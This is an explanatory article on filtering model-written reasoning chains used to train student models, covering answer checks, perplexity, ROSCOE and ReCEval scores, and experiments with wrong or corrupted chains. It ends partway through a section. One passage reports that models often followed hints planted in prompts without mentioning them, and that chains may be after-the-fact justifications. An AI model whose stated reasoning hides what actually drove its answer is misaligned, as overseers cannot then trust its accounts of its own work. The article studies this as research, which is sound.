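# Filtering model-generated reasoning chains for training: general and task-specific quality criteria

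## Reasoning chains as training data, and what a filter selects for

A reasoning chain is the sequence of steps a language model writes before its final answer. Researchers also call it a chain of thought, a trace, a trajectory or a rationale. Models that write such steps tend to solve harder problems, and their chains can be used to train another model, called the student, to work in the same way. The model that writes the chains is called the teacher, and it may be much larger than the student or just an earlier version of it.

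Many reasoning chains generated by a teacher model are poor training data for a student model because they ramble, contradict the problem, or reach the right answer by luck. Developers therefore use a filter, a rule that decides which chains, or which steps of a chain, enter the training set. Some filters use criteria that apply to any task, such as whether each step follows from the one before. Others use criteria specific to one kind of task. Anyone who builds a filter has to decide whether general criteria can find the steps that matter for the task, or whether someone must write criteria for that task.

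### From teacher to training set

Ho, Schmid and Yun (2022) laid out the basic procedure in *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers*. They prompted the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 to think step by step about a question and then answer it, and they discarded any chain whose answer differed from the known one. They then trained student models of 0.3 to 6.7 billion parameters on the remaining chains. They also sampled GPT-3 several times per question, with some randomness in word choice, to get different solutions. On MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, taking 64 samples per question raised the largest student's accuracy from 33% to 53%. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) continued the practice in *OpenThoughts*, drawing 16 answers per question to build a public set of 1.2 million examples in mathematics, code and science.

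The training itself is supervised fine-tuning: the student learns to reproduce the given text token by token, a token being a word or a piece of one. For a question $x$ and a chain $y$ of $T$ tokens, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, write the loss that training drives down as a sum over the tokens:

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's next token. The formula weights every token equally, whether it belongs to the decisive inference or to one of the false starts and "let me double check" pauses that, as *From Weeks to Hours* (2026) points out, fill long chains. Recent practice is similar. *ZGCM-1* (ZGCM Team, 2026), a report on an open 7-billion-parameter model, describes a recipe in which the reasoning, the response and any tool calls count towards the loss, while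 the user's messages serve only as context. With plain fine-tuning, therefore, only the filter can separate good reasoning from bad.

### Four chains about a deposit

An invented case makes the choices easier to see. A tenancy agreement obliges the landlord to repay a deposit 14 days after a written request, but the clock starts only when the tenant returns the keys. Dana wrote on 1 March and returned the keys on 10 March. Is the landlord late on 20 March? No: the count runs from 10 March, so the deposit is due on 24 March. Suppose that a teacher, sampled four times, produces these chains:

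- Chain A: "The deposit is due 14 days after a written request, but the clock starts only when the tenant returns the keys. Dana wrote on 1 March and returned the keys on 10 March. So the clock started on 10 March. Fourteen days later is 24 March. On 20 March the landlord still has time. Answer: no."
- Chain B: "Dana asked for the deposit in writing on 1 March. Fourteen days after 1 March is 25 March. 20 March comes before 25 March. Answer: no."
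- Chain C: "The agreement sets a clear deadline for the deposit. It is due 14 days after a written request, and the clock starts only when the tenant returns the keys. Dana made the request in writing and also returned the keys, so she has met both conditions. By 20 March the landlord has had the time that the agreement allows. Answer: yes."
- Chain D: "Keys back 10 March, so due 24 March. Answer: no."

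Chain B leaves out the keys and changes 15 March to 25 March, but the two mistakes cancel out. Real chains can also reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning. Chandra and colleagues print one from Gemma-2-27B, a Google model, that counts the ways to pick four courses, counts some of them twice, and still reaches the correct total of nine. Chain C reads smoothly and quotes the right clause but never works out a date. Chain D consists of a single inference, which settles the case.

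A check of the final answer would keep A, B and D. A reader who grades for clarity and completeness without doing the sum might well keep A and C.

### Filtering questions, chains or steps

A filter can act on the question, on the whole chain or on a single step, and the three call for different evidence.

Question filters remove problems, along with every chain that the teacher wrote for them. *Turing LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes one that samples at least four responses per question from the current student, checks each answer, and keeps the question only if at least two responses succeed and at least two fail. If the student got Dana's case right every time, this filter would remove all four chains, including A. The outcome depends on which model does the sampling, because a problem can be too hard for one model, useful to a second and trivial for a third, as Li, Zhao and colleagues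 (2026) stress in *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data*. Guha and colleagues filtered questions with cruder signals, keeping those that a language model rated hardest or those that drew the longest responses. The better of these methods beat random selection by about 4% in mathematics and 6% in code.

A chain filter keeps or discards each chain as a whole. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes using the open model gpt-oss-120b to write reasoning and answers, running three stages of filtering, and keeping only the samples with the top score of 5 on all five grading dimensions. Even a filter this strict cannot separate the accurate second sentence of chain C from the bad conclusion that follows.

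Step filters can, but they need a definition of a step. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) splits chains at blank lines. Split this way, chains from Alibaba's small Qwen3 models had dozens of steps, sometimes over a hundred, and hundreds to more than a thousand with the models' longer "thinking" mode switched on. Splitting at full stops would give different steps and therefore different scores, and chain D has one step or two depending on whether a comma counts as a break.

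### Three meanings of quality

When a paper reports that its filter selects "high-quality" reasoning, "high-quality" can mean at least three things. A person or an LLM judge (a language model prompted to grade text against a written rubric) may find the chain clear and sound. The chain may be causally faithful, meaning that it reflects the computation that actually produced the teacher's answer. Or training on the chain may improve the student. Guha and colleagues use this last meaning, treating the dataset that yields the best model as the best one.

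How a reasoning step reads may not reflect its effect on the answer. Du and colleagues describe a long solution to a geometry problem in which the model twice stops to consider whether it has made an error. The two sentences look much alike, but the first left the model's chance of reaching its eventual answer unchanged, while the second, which exposed a sign error in the position of a single point, raised it from about 52% to about 94%. Whole chains can also mislead. In earlier studies that Du and colleagues review, researchers planted hints in prompts and found that models often followed the hint without mentioning it in their reasoning. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) raises the general concern that a coherent and plausible chain may be a justification that the model composed after the fact.

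Unfaithful chains are probably less of a problem for someone who only wants a better student than for someone who wants to audit the teacher. The student is trained on the teacher's text, not its internal computation. If the teacher guessed "no" and then wrote chain D to justify the guess, chain D would still show the right inference. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) offers some indirect support. It found that unfaithful reasoning had only a weak or inconsistent association with wrong answers across mathematical and multi-step question-answering tasks. However, that result concerns models as they answer questions, so it provides little evidence about what a student would learn from their chains.

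Chains that people find clear may not make the best training data. In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) trained student models on several kinds of chain for questions about events that overlap in time. Some chains came from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model known for its long-winded output, and others from a rule-based procedure that guaranteed correct steps. The study also had 100 people rate the chains, 25 for each kind. On questions about clarity and consistency, they gave the R1 chains between 3.3 and 3.5 out of 5 and the rule-built chains between 4.5 and 4.9. Yet the R1 chains produced the most accurate student in every case but one, and the rule-built chains produced the weakest. A filter tuned to human approval could therefore have discarded the better training data, although the experiment cannot show that unclear writing helps, because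 the two kinds of chain also differ greatly in length and format.

Correctness is also an imperfect criterion. Chandra and colleagues trained Gemma-2-2B on three sets of 594 solutions to grade-school mathematics problems. The model reached 29% accuracy with human-written solutions, 38% with model-written chains that had right answers, and 40% with model-written chains that had wrong answers. They suggest that many wrong chains contain mostly sound steps, in a style that is easy for the student model to learn. But on Countdown, a puzzle in which one must combine given numbers to reach a target, right-answer chains led to 36% accuracy and wrong-answer chains to only 16%. Failed attempts seem to be less useful for training when a puzzle requires one exact sequence of operations.

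Usefulness also depends on the student. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) collected answers to the same 5,000 mathematics problems from 11 teacher models and trained five student models on each teacher's chains. LLaMA-3.1-8B scored higher when trained on chains from DeepSeek-R1 than on chains from the far smaller Qwen-3-8B (28.1% against 26.5%), but Qwen-2.5-7B scored higher with the Qwen-3-8B chains (52.0% against 47.3%). In *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026), Kimi-K3 had the best score of the teachers but produced the worst student, which picked up the length of its teacher's reasoning without the performance. Usefulness, the third meaning, therefore describes how well a chain suits a particular student, whereas the first two describe a chain, or a chain and its author.

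### General and task-specific criteria

A general criterion is a quality measure applied unchanged to any task. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (Pathak, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses four. An LLM judge grades each chain from 1 to 5 for faithfulness, coherence, utility and factuality, with the same rubric for school arithmetic, common-sense questions and graduate-level science. Here "faithfulness" means that the chain is internally consistent, and "factuality" means that it agrees with the problem statement. Other sets of metrics use "faithfulness" for agreement with the problem statement, which is better called grounding. Neither usage refers to causal faithfulness.

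A task-specific criterion specifies what a correct solution to one kind of task must contain or avoid. For deposits under Dana's agreement, it might require the chain to count the 14 days from the request or the return of the keys, whichever is later. Chains A and D pass this check, while B and C fail. The check takes little compute and tests the point that decides the case. But writing it requires understanding the agreement, and it is useless for a question about sales tax. Chandra and colleagues applied a check of this type when they gathered wrong-answer chains for Countdown, keeping only those whose final expression obeyed the puzzle's rules.

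Comparing final answers is partly general and partly task-specific, because the procedure is the same for every task but each question needs its own answer key. The comparison ignores the reasoning that led to the answer.

General criteria are attractive because they scale. The ZGCM Team removed malformed examples with rule-based checks, then had a model grade the rest on criteria such as educational value, logical soundness and step-by-step coherence. Dropping about half the pool raised the mean score over six benchmarks from 67.78 to 68.83. The score on BBH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks, rose by 10.10 points, but the total across all six rose by only 6.3, so the other five fell by about 3.8 points combined. A filter can therefore raise the average while helping one task and mildly harming others.

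### Surprisal and perplexity

One family of general measures needs no judge at all, only the probabilities that a language model assigns to text. The surprisal of a token is its negative log-probability given the tokens before it, and perplexity is the exponential of the average surprisal over a text of $T$ tokens:

$$s_t = -\ln p(y_t \mid \text{context}), \qquad \text{perplexity} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} s_t\right)$$

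If a model gives the three tokens in "due 24 March" probabilities of 0.5, 0.02 and 0.8, their surprisals are 0.69, 3.91 and 0.22. The average is 1.61 and the perplexity is 5, which means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens. If the model fails to account for the keys and gives "15" a probability of 0.16 in the same place, "due 15 March" has a perplexity of 2.5. The wrong date gets a lower perplexity than the right one because perplexity measures only how predictable the text is to the model.

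The fine-tuning loss above is the same quantity in another form, the sum of the chain's surprisals under the student. A chain's perplexity under the student before training therefore indicates how much the chain differs from what the student would already write.

To interpret a perplexity score, readers need to know which text was scored, which model scored it and what context that model was given. The text might be the whole chain, the final answer or only the opening. *Reasoning Quality Emerges Early* (2026) identifies difficult chains by the loss on their first 100 tokens, computed with a deliberately perturbed copy of the pretrained model. Chandra and colleagues used an unmodified base model when they reported that paraphrasing human solutions lowered their perplexity from 3.996 to 3.873. A different base model would have given different figures.

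Context can change perplexity more than that. In the deposit example, a preceding sentence that says the clock started on 10 March might raise the probability of "24" from 0.02 to 0.31, and the perplexity of the same three tokens would fall from 5 to about 2. Yang and colleagues scored real chains with full context (everything before each token) and with local context (only the last few sentences). Under Qwen-2.5-7B, chains from Qwen-3-8B had an average surprisal of 0.65 with full context and 1.16 with local context, which correspond to perplexities of roughly 1.9 and 3.2. The six teachers whose scores they compared ranked the same under both methods. But a rule that keeps chains from teachers with an average surprisal below 1.0 would accept five of the six with full context and none with local context.

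## Filtering by final answer and by simple rules

Most developers check whether a chain ends in the right answer before they compute its perplexity or have a model grade it, since checking the answer takes less compute. Ho and colleagues used only this check, and it is still the usual first filter when questions have an answer key. Developers often add a few rules that don't assess the reasoning, such as a maximum length or a ban on repeated phrases.

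### Comparing answers

A program has to find the answer in the teacher's response and check whether it matches the answer key. Ji, Tian and colleagues (2025) describe one way to do this in *AM-Thinking-v1*, a report on a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model from the Chinese company Beike. For mathematics, their program takes the last boxed expression in the response and gives it to a tool that treats different notations for the same value as equal. For code, it runs the submitted program and accepts it only if it passes every test case.

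Reference answers may be wrong. Ji and colleagues found many faulty ones in public mathematics datasets, so they sampled DeepSeek-R1 several times per question and compared its most common answer with the reference. Where the two differed, they asked OpenAI's o4-mini as well, and if it gave the same answer as DeepSeek-R1, they replaced the reference with that answer. This corrects many errors, but it could also replace a correct answer with a wrong one if both models make the same mistake.

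Ji and colleagues dropped proof problems and questions with several parts because they do not suit the check. They also considered multiple-choice questions unsuitable, but had so many that they rewrote them as fill-in-the-blank questions instead of discarding them.

### Length, repetition, format and perplexity

The same report lists simple filtering rules. Ji and colleagues discarded a response if a phrase above a minimum length occurred several times in a row, if the thinking part or the answer part was missing or incomplete, if the example exceeded 32,000 tokens, or if its perplexity under the team's earlier 32-billion-parameter model was above a preset threshold. The final training set held about 2.84 million examples. The ZGCM Team's rule-based checks for malformed examples serve the same purpose.

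Each rule can catch bad chains that the others miss. *In Good GRACEs* (Panigrahi, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a study of how to choose a teacher, points out that the more often a text repeats itself, the more predictable its next token becomes. A chain stuck in a loop can therefore have a very low perplexity and pass a perplexity ceiling, but the repetition rule will catch it.

A perplexity ceiling also detects bad reasoning poorly. Chandra and colleagues asked a teacher model to write thoroughly flawed solutions to competition mathematics problems, with invented formulas and false lemmas. At the start of training, Gemma-2-2B had an average loss of 0.59 on these chains, 0.57 on chains with right answers and 0.86 on correct solutions written by people. A ceiling set between the averages for the flawed chains and the human solutions would keep most of the flawed chains and remove most of the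 human solutions.

Chain length is slightly more informative. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) compared chains from Qwen3 and from OpenAI's open model gpt-oss on two sets of mathematics problems, and found that chains with right answers were shorter on average than chains with wrong ones. Part of that gap may arise because hard problems produce both long chains and errors. But even after adjusting for each problem's typical chain length, accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, rose with length up to a point and then fell. A fixed length cap probably removes some hopeless chains, but also a disproportionate share of the hard problems. A cap set relative to the other chains for the same question would remove fewer hard problems.

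A length limit that is too tight cuts off sound reasoning. Ho and colleagues found that with a limit of 128 tokens, GPT-3 finished only 44% of its chains for AQUA, a set of five-choice algebra questions. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, it finished 96%, and its accuracy rose from 30% to 35%. But the longer chains were not clearly better for training. When Ho and colleagues raised the limit on training chains from 128 to 512 tokens, the accuracy of their largest student model fell from 24% to 19% on AQUA and rose from 6.8% to 8.0% on grade-school problems. Guessing gives 20% on AQUA, so these differences are weak evidence.

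All four deposit chains would pass the length, repetition and format rules because they are short, complete and free of loops. Such rules are worth applying because they remove broken text with almost no compute, but they cannot distinguish chain A from chain C.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

The answer check rejects chain C but keeps chain B, and real datasets contain many chains like B. Ho and colleagues read GPT-3's solutions to Date Understanding, a set of multiple-choice questions about calendar dates. GPT-3 answered 170 of the 258 training questions correctly, but its reasoning was sound in only 123 of those 170. The other 47 chains, or 28%, contained wrong or misleading steps.

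Kawabata and Sugawara (2024) found a far higher proportion of invalid chains among those with right answers in *Rationale-Aware Answer Verification by Pairwise Self-Evaluation*. They had Llama-2 7B, a small and now old model, answer yes/no questions from StrategyQA, each of which requires several facts. It gave the right answer 59% of the time, but GPT-4, given the relevant facts, judged only 19% of those right-answer chains to be valid. GPT-4's verdicts agreed reasonably well with the researchers' own on 100 chains (a Cohen's kappa of 0.62, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

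Simple arithmetic accounts for much of the difference. Suppose that a share $r$ of the teacher's chains reason soundly and always reach the right answer, and that an unsound chain still lands on the right answer with probability $g$. Among the chains that pass the check, the unsound share is

$$u = \frac{(1-r)\,g}{r + (1-r)\,g}$$

On StrategyQA, $r$ is 0.59 × 0.19, or about 0.11. To reach the 59% total, $g$ must be about 0.54, so unsound chains reached the right answer about as often as a coin toss would. This makes $u$ 81%. On Date Understanding, $r$ is 0.48, $g$ is 0.35, about twice the rate for blind guessing, and $u$ is 28%. The final-answer check becomes more reliable as the teacher improves and as the number of possible answers grows.

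This is a good reason to rewrite multiple-choice questions, whether or not it was Ji and colleagues' reason. Dana's case has two possible answers. If the question were "By what date must the landlord repay the deposit?", chain B would fail because its reasoning gives 25 March, chain C would fail because its reasoning gives no date, and chains A and D would pass with 24 March. An ordinary answer check on the rewritten question can therefore replace the task-specific criterion described earlier, but someone still has to understand the agreement well enough to know that the question should ask for the due date.

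Even with open-ended answers, $g$ is not zero. Chandra and colleagues read ten chains with correct answers from each of two teachers and judged four of Gemma's and two of Qwen's to be fundamentally flawed. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that errors cancel out, or do not matter, more often than one would expect from guessing.

To measure how much the flawed chains hurt, Ho and colleagues trained separate students on the 123 hand-checked chains and on a random 123 of the 170 that had passed the answer check. They put the benefit of hand-checking at 5 to 8%, but the results in their table vary more than that. Accuracy rose from 18.9% to 28.8% for the middle-sized student and from 50.5% to 55.0% for the largest, while the smallest performed at chance with both sets. The test had only 111 questions, so the largest student's gain amounts to five questions.

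Hand-checking also removed 47 chains, and that mattered more. When trained on all 170 chains, including the flawed ones, the middle-sized student reached 38.7% and the largest 60.4%, both well above their results with the hand-checked set. Sampling more chains made an even bigger difference. With eight samples per question, filtered only by final answer, the largest student reached 83.8%. At least on this task, a developer with a fixed budget would have done better to spend it on more samples than on more careful reading.

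Final-answer accuracy may hide some of the harm, though. Kawabata and Sugawara trained verifiers, which are models that choose the best of several candidate solutions. One verifier learned from chains that had only passed the answer check. The other learned from chains selected by their method, REPS, in which the model that wrote the chains compares right-answer chains in pairs and keeps the winner of a knockout tournament. Each verifier then had to pick the one valid solution out of five. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the first verifier succeeded 38.9% of the time and the second 53.1%. On StrategyQA, they succeeded 30.1% and 39.0% of the time. But when the verifiers only had to find right answers among ordinary samples, accuracy on ARC-Challenge rose only from 52.4% to 54.8%, so measuring answers alone would have missed most of the improvement in reasoning. Because these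 were verifiers, not students that write chains, the result only suggests that experiments such as Ho and colleagues' might miss a similar difference.

### When the check helps and when it hurts

Two recent experiments compared training with and without the answer check and came to opposite results.

*CLI-Universe* (Hua, Yao et al., 2026) trained Qwen3-32B to carry out tasks by typing commands into a terminal. Each training trajectory includes the teacher's actions as well as its reasoning, and counts as successful if the computer's final state passes every test. The student scored 33.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 when trained on only the 6,000 successful trajectories, compared with 28.2% when trained on all 10,000. The filtered set gave the better result even though more data steadily improved a smaller student in the same project.

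Panigrahi and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter LLaMA model on answers to grade-school mathematics questions from 15 teacher models, drawing 16 responses per question at each of several sampling temperatures. For the filtered version, they removed the wrong responses and repeated correct ones to bring each set back to 16. Students trained on the filtered sets generally did worse than those trained on the unfiltered sets. Panigrahi and colleagues also cite the *OpenThoughts* study, which found that filtering made little difference.

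Fewer distinct chains may explain part of the loss in mathematics. If a teacher answers a question correctly 4 times out of 16, the filtered set contains four different chains, each repeated about four times. But the filtered terminal set was also smaller and still performed better, so quantity cannot fully explain the loss.

The check also changes the mix of questions the student sees. If the teacher generates 16 chains per question, a question it solves 95% of the time keeps about 15 of them. A question it solves 5% of the time keeps 0.8 on average, and has a $0.95^{16}$, or 44%, chance of losing all 16. The two questions had equal weight before filtering, but afterwards the easy one has 19 times the weight of the hard one on average. Refilling makes the numbers equal again for questions that still have at least one chain, but a hard question may then be represented by 16 copies of the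 same chain, and questions with no correct answers remain missing.

Hua and colleagues had much less of this problem. Before comparing the two training sets, they kept only tasks that an agent failed without a hint and solved with one, so the success filter could not leave a set made up mostly of trivial tasks. Their tests were also hard to pass by luck. Each test had to fail on the untouched system and pass after a reference solution was applied, so $g$ was probably close to zero.

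Finally, wrong chains differ between tasks. A failed solution to a school problem may be sound except for one multiplication error, whereas a failed terminal session may contain a long series of commands that make no progress, and supervised fine-tuning teaches the student to reproduce all of them. Hua and colleagues similarly attribute the lower score to noise from failed and incomplete interactions. The two studies also used students of very different sizes, so all these explanations remain conjecture. Settling the question would require an experiment that holds the questions and the number of distinct chains fixed and varies only whether the answers are right.

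### Training on wrong and corrupted chains

Other researchers have trained on chains that the answer check would reject, or on chains that they had damaged on purpose. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) did both in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*. They first trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 right-answer chains from QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from Alibaba. They then repeated the training with the same number of wrong-answer chains and with altered copies of the original set. Some alterations changed the content of the steps, by replacing digits at random or removing phrases such as "wait" and "let me think again". Others shuffled, deleted or inserted steps. The table gives the student's mean accuracy over four mathematics benchmarks.

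| Chains used for training | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (the student before training) | 56.7% |
| Right answers, unaltered | 66.3% |
| Wrong answers | 63.1% |
| Half of the digits replaced | 64.2% |
| 70% of the digits replaced | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced | 2.7% |
| All "wait"-type phrases removed | 63.0% |
| Two-thirds of the steps shuffled | 57.2% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| Two-thirds of the steps deleted | 53.5% |
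| All steps deleted, final solution kept | 49.5% |
| Steps inserted, at the highest rate | 44.5% |

Training on wrong answers lowered the student's score by 3.2 points, mostly because it solved three fewer of the 30 problems on AIME 2024. Scrambling the steps lowered the score far more. Yet the scrambled chains would pass an answer check, because Li and colleagues altered only the thinking part and left the correct written solution at the end. In this experiment, a filter based only on final answers would have kept the worst training sets and removed one of the better ones.

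After training on chains with two-thirds of their steps deleted, the student was less accurate than before training, even though it wrote nine times as much and used words such as "wait" 45 times as often. It had learned to sound like a reasoning model, but to reason better it apparently needed to see how one step leads to the next, including the dead ends and the recoveries from them.

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. Each training example included a log of the steps taken by A*, a standard search algorithm, followed by the path. The log follows formal rules, so a program can check every line, which is impossible with ordinary prose. The researchers swapped the logs between mazes so that each log was unrelated to its maze. Models trained on the swapped logs performed about as well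 as models trained on the correct ones, and better on types of maze that they had not seen in training. Models trained only on correct logs often wrote invalid logs and still found a valid path.

This result does not necessarily contradict Li and colleagues, because a swapped log is still orderly even though it is irrelevant to its problem. Each line follows from the one before, only in another maze, whereas shuffling and deletion destroy that order. Students may learn the form of an orderly search from both correct and swapped logs, though this is a guess that neither study tested. The maze result is also weak evidence about fine-tuning a pretrained model on prose, because it comes from models with no previous training, a single type of problem and a rigid notation. On this task, a filter for grounding would have rejected every swapped log without improving the results.

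Flawed chains can still harm a student model. Chandra and colleagues trained Gemma-2-2B on right-answer chains mixed with deliberately flawed solutions. With no flawed chains, the student scored 23% on competition mathematics. It scored 18% when a quarter of the chains were flawed, 14% when half were, and 8% when all were, compared with 12% before any training. Chains that had gone wrong naturally gave 19%, so they seem to be about as useful as a mixture that is three-quarters sound. Chandra and colleagues connect these results with earlier work on noisy training data, in which isolated miscalculations did little harm but logical errors that spoiled every later step did a lot. Randomly replaced digits are like isolated miscalculations, which may be why Li and colleagues could corrupt so many of them.

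The harm from training on wrong answers also varies with the task, as the contrast between grade-school problems and Countdown showed. Chandra and colleagues' other results fell between those two. On competition mathematics, Gemma-2-2B scored 4 points lower when trained on wrong-answer chains than on right-answer ones, and the larger Gemma-2-9B scored 2 points lower. On short Python programs, the drop was 2 to 6 points, depending on the student. Checking the answer therefore looks most valuable for puzzles and terminal tasks, and least valuable for multi-step problems in which most of a failed attempt is still correct arithmetic.

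A filter that discards chains with wrong answers also discards the good reasoning in them. *Don't Think Longer, Think Wisely* (2025) took wrong-answer chains from DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, a small reasoning model, stopped each one at successive points, and estimated the probability that the model would answer correctly if it had to finish there. In a non-trivial share of the chains, that probability was high at some point before the model went on to a wrong answer. To keep the useful part of such a chain, a filter needs a score for each step, because the final answer doesn't show where the reasoning went wrong.

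## Scoring the text of a chain: faithfulness, informativeness, coherence

An answer check needs an answer key, and it leaves chains like B in the training set. Automatic text scores are meant to measure the quality of the reasoning itself from the problem and the chain. *ROSCOE* (Golovneva, Chen and colleagues, 2022) introduced a suite of 18 such scores, and much of the later work draws on it. The paper sorted the errors of GPT-3-era models into nine types, including hallucination, repetition and missing steps, and designed the scores to detect them. Each score runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is best. Some require a human-written solution for comparison, which a developer who filters new chains rarely has. The scores described below do not need one.

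### How ROSCOE scores a chain

ROSCOE converts each step of the chain and each sentence of the problem into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. The cosine of the angle between two embeddings measures their similarity, and it is 1 when they point the same way. For a step $h_i$ and the problem sentences $s_1, \ldots, s_T$, the alignment of the step is

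$$\text{align}(h_i \to s) = \frac{1 + \max_j \cos(h_i, s_j)}{2}$$

Faithfulness-Step is the average alignment of the chain's $N$ steps. Informativeness-Step averages that figure with the same quantity in the opposite direction, from each problem sentence to the step that resembles it most:

$$F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{align}(h_i \to s), \qquad I = \frac{1}{2}\left[F + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \text{align}(s_t \to h)\right]$$

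Faithfulness-Step falls when steps are off topic. Informativeness-Step falls in that case too, and also when the chain leaves out part of the problem. Neither score tests whether a step follows from what comes before it. A sentence copied from the problem gets the maximum alignment, while a step that derives something new usually doesn't closely match any sentence in the problem and so lowers the average.

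Self-Consistency uses a natural language inference model, a classifier that estimates whether one text entails another, contradicts it or does neither. If $p_{\text{contr}}$ is the estimated probability of a contradiction, then

$$\text{Self-Consistency} = 1 - \max_{j<i}\, p_{\text{contr}}(h_i, h_j)$$

A single likely contradiction anywhere in the chain makes this score low. A companion score, Source-Consistency, compares steps with problem sentences in the same way. Together they can detect a chain in which Dana returns the keys on 10 March but still has them on 15 March. Both compare only two sentences at a time, so they miss conflicts that appear only when three facts are combined.

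Perplexity-Chain is 1 divided by the chain's perplexity under GPT-2 Large, a general language model from 2019. The score can catch garbled language but not a wrong date, as the earlier example of the two due dates showed. Because GPT-2 is not the model that will learn from the chain, the score also gives little information about how well the chain suits that model.

### "Faithfulness" here means grounding

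ROSCOE's faithfulness score measures whether the steps of a chain are grounded in the problem, not whether they led the model to its answer. The score is computed only from the text of the problem and the chain, so if one teacher model worked through the steps and another guessed the answer and wrote the same steps afterwards, both chains would get the same score.

Later work sometimes combines the two ideas. *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales* (Li, Ganti and colleagues, 2025) defines faithfulness as being "supported by the model's actual computation or the provided evidence". A chain could meet one of these conditions and fail the other. A developer who filters with ROSCOE can claim that the chains stay close to the problem, but not that they show how the teacher reached its answers.

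### Scoring the deposit chains

The table applies the formulas to the four deposit chains, using invented cosine values. It leaves out the answer lines, which ROSCOE would count as steps.

| Chain | Highest cosine for each step | Faithfulness-Step | Informativeness-Step | Self-Consistency | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.96, 1.00, 0.60, 0.40, 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.95 | Sound |
| B | 0.70, 0.44, 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.96 | Two errors that cancel out |
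| C | 0.66, 0.96, 0.78, 0.64 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.96 | Wrong |
| D | 0.44 | 0.72 | 0.70 | No pair to compare | Sound |

Chain D has an average cosine of 0.44, so its Faithfulness-Step is (1 + 0.44) / 2, or 0.72. Chain C has an average cosine of 0.76, so its score is 0.88. The informativeness column is also calculated from the highest cosine for each of the problem's three sentences. These values are 0.96, 1.00 and 0.64 for chain A; 0.60, 0.70 and 0.48 for B; 0.96, 0.78 and 0.64 for C; and 0.36, 0.44 and 0.28 for D.

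Chain C gets the highest faithfulness score of the four, largely because its second sentence restates the rule almost word for word. It scores higher than even chain A, because A also works out two dates, in steps that don't closely resemble anything in the problem. If D began with A's opening sentence, D's faithfulness score would rise from 0.72 to 0.85, even though its reasoning would be the same. A filter with a cut-off of 0.80 on either alignment score would keep A and C and discard B and D.

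Self-Consistency doesn't help. The mistake in chain C is the claim in its last step that by 20 March the landlord has had all the time the agreement allows. No single sentence in the problem or the chain contradicts that claim, and the conflict appears only when a reader combines the 14-day period with the dates 10 March and 20 March. Chain B's miscounted date conflicts with the calendar, not with another sentence. Chain D has only one step, so the developer has to decide what Self-Consistency value to give it.

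These numbers are made up, but real chains annotated by experts show the same effect. Golovneva and colleagues had experts mark errors in GPT-3's chains for DROP, a set of questions that require counting or arithmetic over a paragraph. Chains with redundant information tended to get higher faithfulness and informativeness scores than chains without it. In a random pair of one redundant and one non-redundant chain, the redundant one has the higher Faithfulness-Step score about 78% of the time.

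### ReCEval: valid steps and useful steps

*RECEVAL* (Prasad, Saha and colleagues, 2023) treats a chain as an informal proof. It judges each step by whether it makes a valid inference and whether it brings the reader closer to the answer, and gives no credit for merely resembling the problem.

The first validity check splits each sentence into claims and labels the last one the conclusion and the others premises, with some adjustment for sentence structure. An inference model then estimates the probability that the premises entail the conclusion. A second check, much like ROSCOE's, tests whether the conclusion contradicts the problem or any earlier conclusion.

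For informativeness, they measure how much a step raises the probability of the answer $\hat{a}$ that the chain reaches:

$$\text{gain}_i = \log g(\hat{a} \mid h_1, \ldots, h_i) - \log g'(\hat{a} \mid h_1, \ldots, h_{i-1})$$

Here $g$ and $g'$ are language models trained to predict the answer with and without the new step. The chain's score on each measure is the score of its worst step.

On the deposit chains, informativeness now favours D. Suppose that the scoring model also reads the problem and initially gives "no" a probability of 50%. If D's only step raises this to 90%, the gain is $\ln(0.9/0.5)$, or 0.59. The first sentence of A only repeats the rule, so its gain is about zero. A chain's score is that of its worst step, so A as a whole also scores about zero. C's opening sentence lowers its chain's score to about zero too.

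But ReCEval might still miss the error in C. The final step counts as informative because it makes "yes", the answer C reaches, more probable, and it doesn't contradict any single sentence. The strict entailment check would probably penalise D, because "keys back 10 March" does not entail "due 24 March" without the 14-day rule, which D leaves unstated. Because ordinary reasoning omits premises, Prasad and colleagues also offer a looser version of the check that measures how much the premises help to predict the conclusion.

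Scoring a chain by its worst step also penalizes good chains. Prasad and colleagues computed the gains for human-written solutions from EntailmentBank, a set of science questions with written-out deductions. Every step had a positive gain in 73% of the solutions, compared with 35 to 39% of copies to which they had added a useless step. A filter that required a positive gain at every step would discard more than a quarter of the good solutions. Requiring a positive total over every three consecutive steps instead would keep 92% of the good solutions, but also 81 to 83% of the padded ones.

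### How well the scores detect errors

To test ROSCOE, Golovneva and colleagues took human-written solutions from six datasets and damaged half of the solutions by rule, for instance by repeating, deleting or negating a step or changing a number. They also had five expert annotators mark the errors in 965 chains that language models had written for five other datasets.

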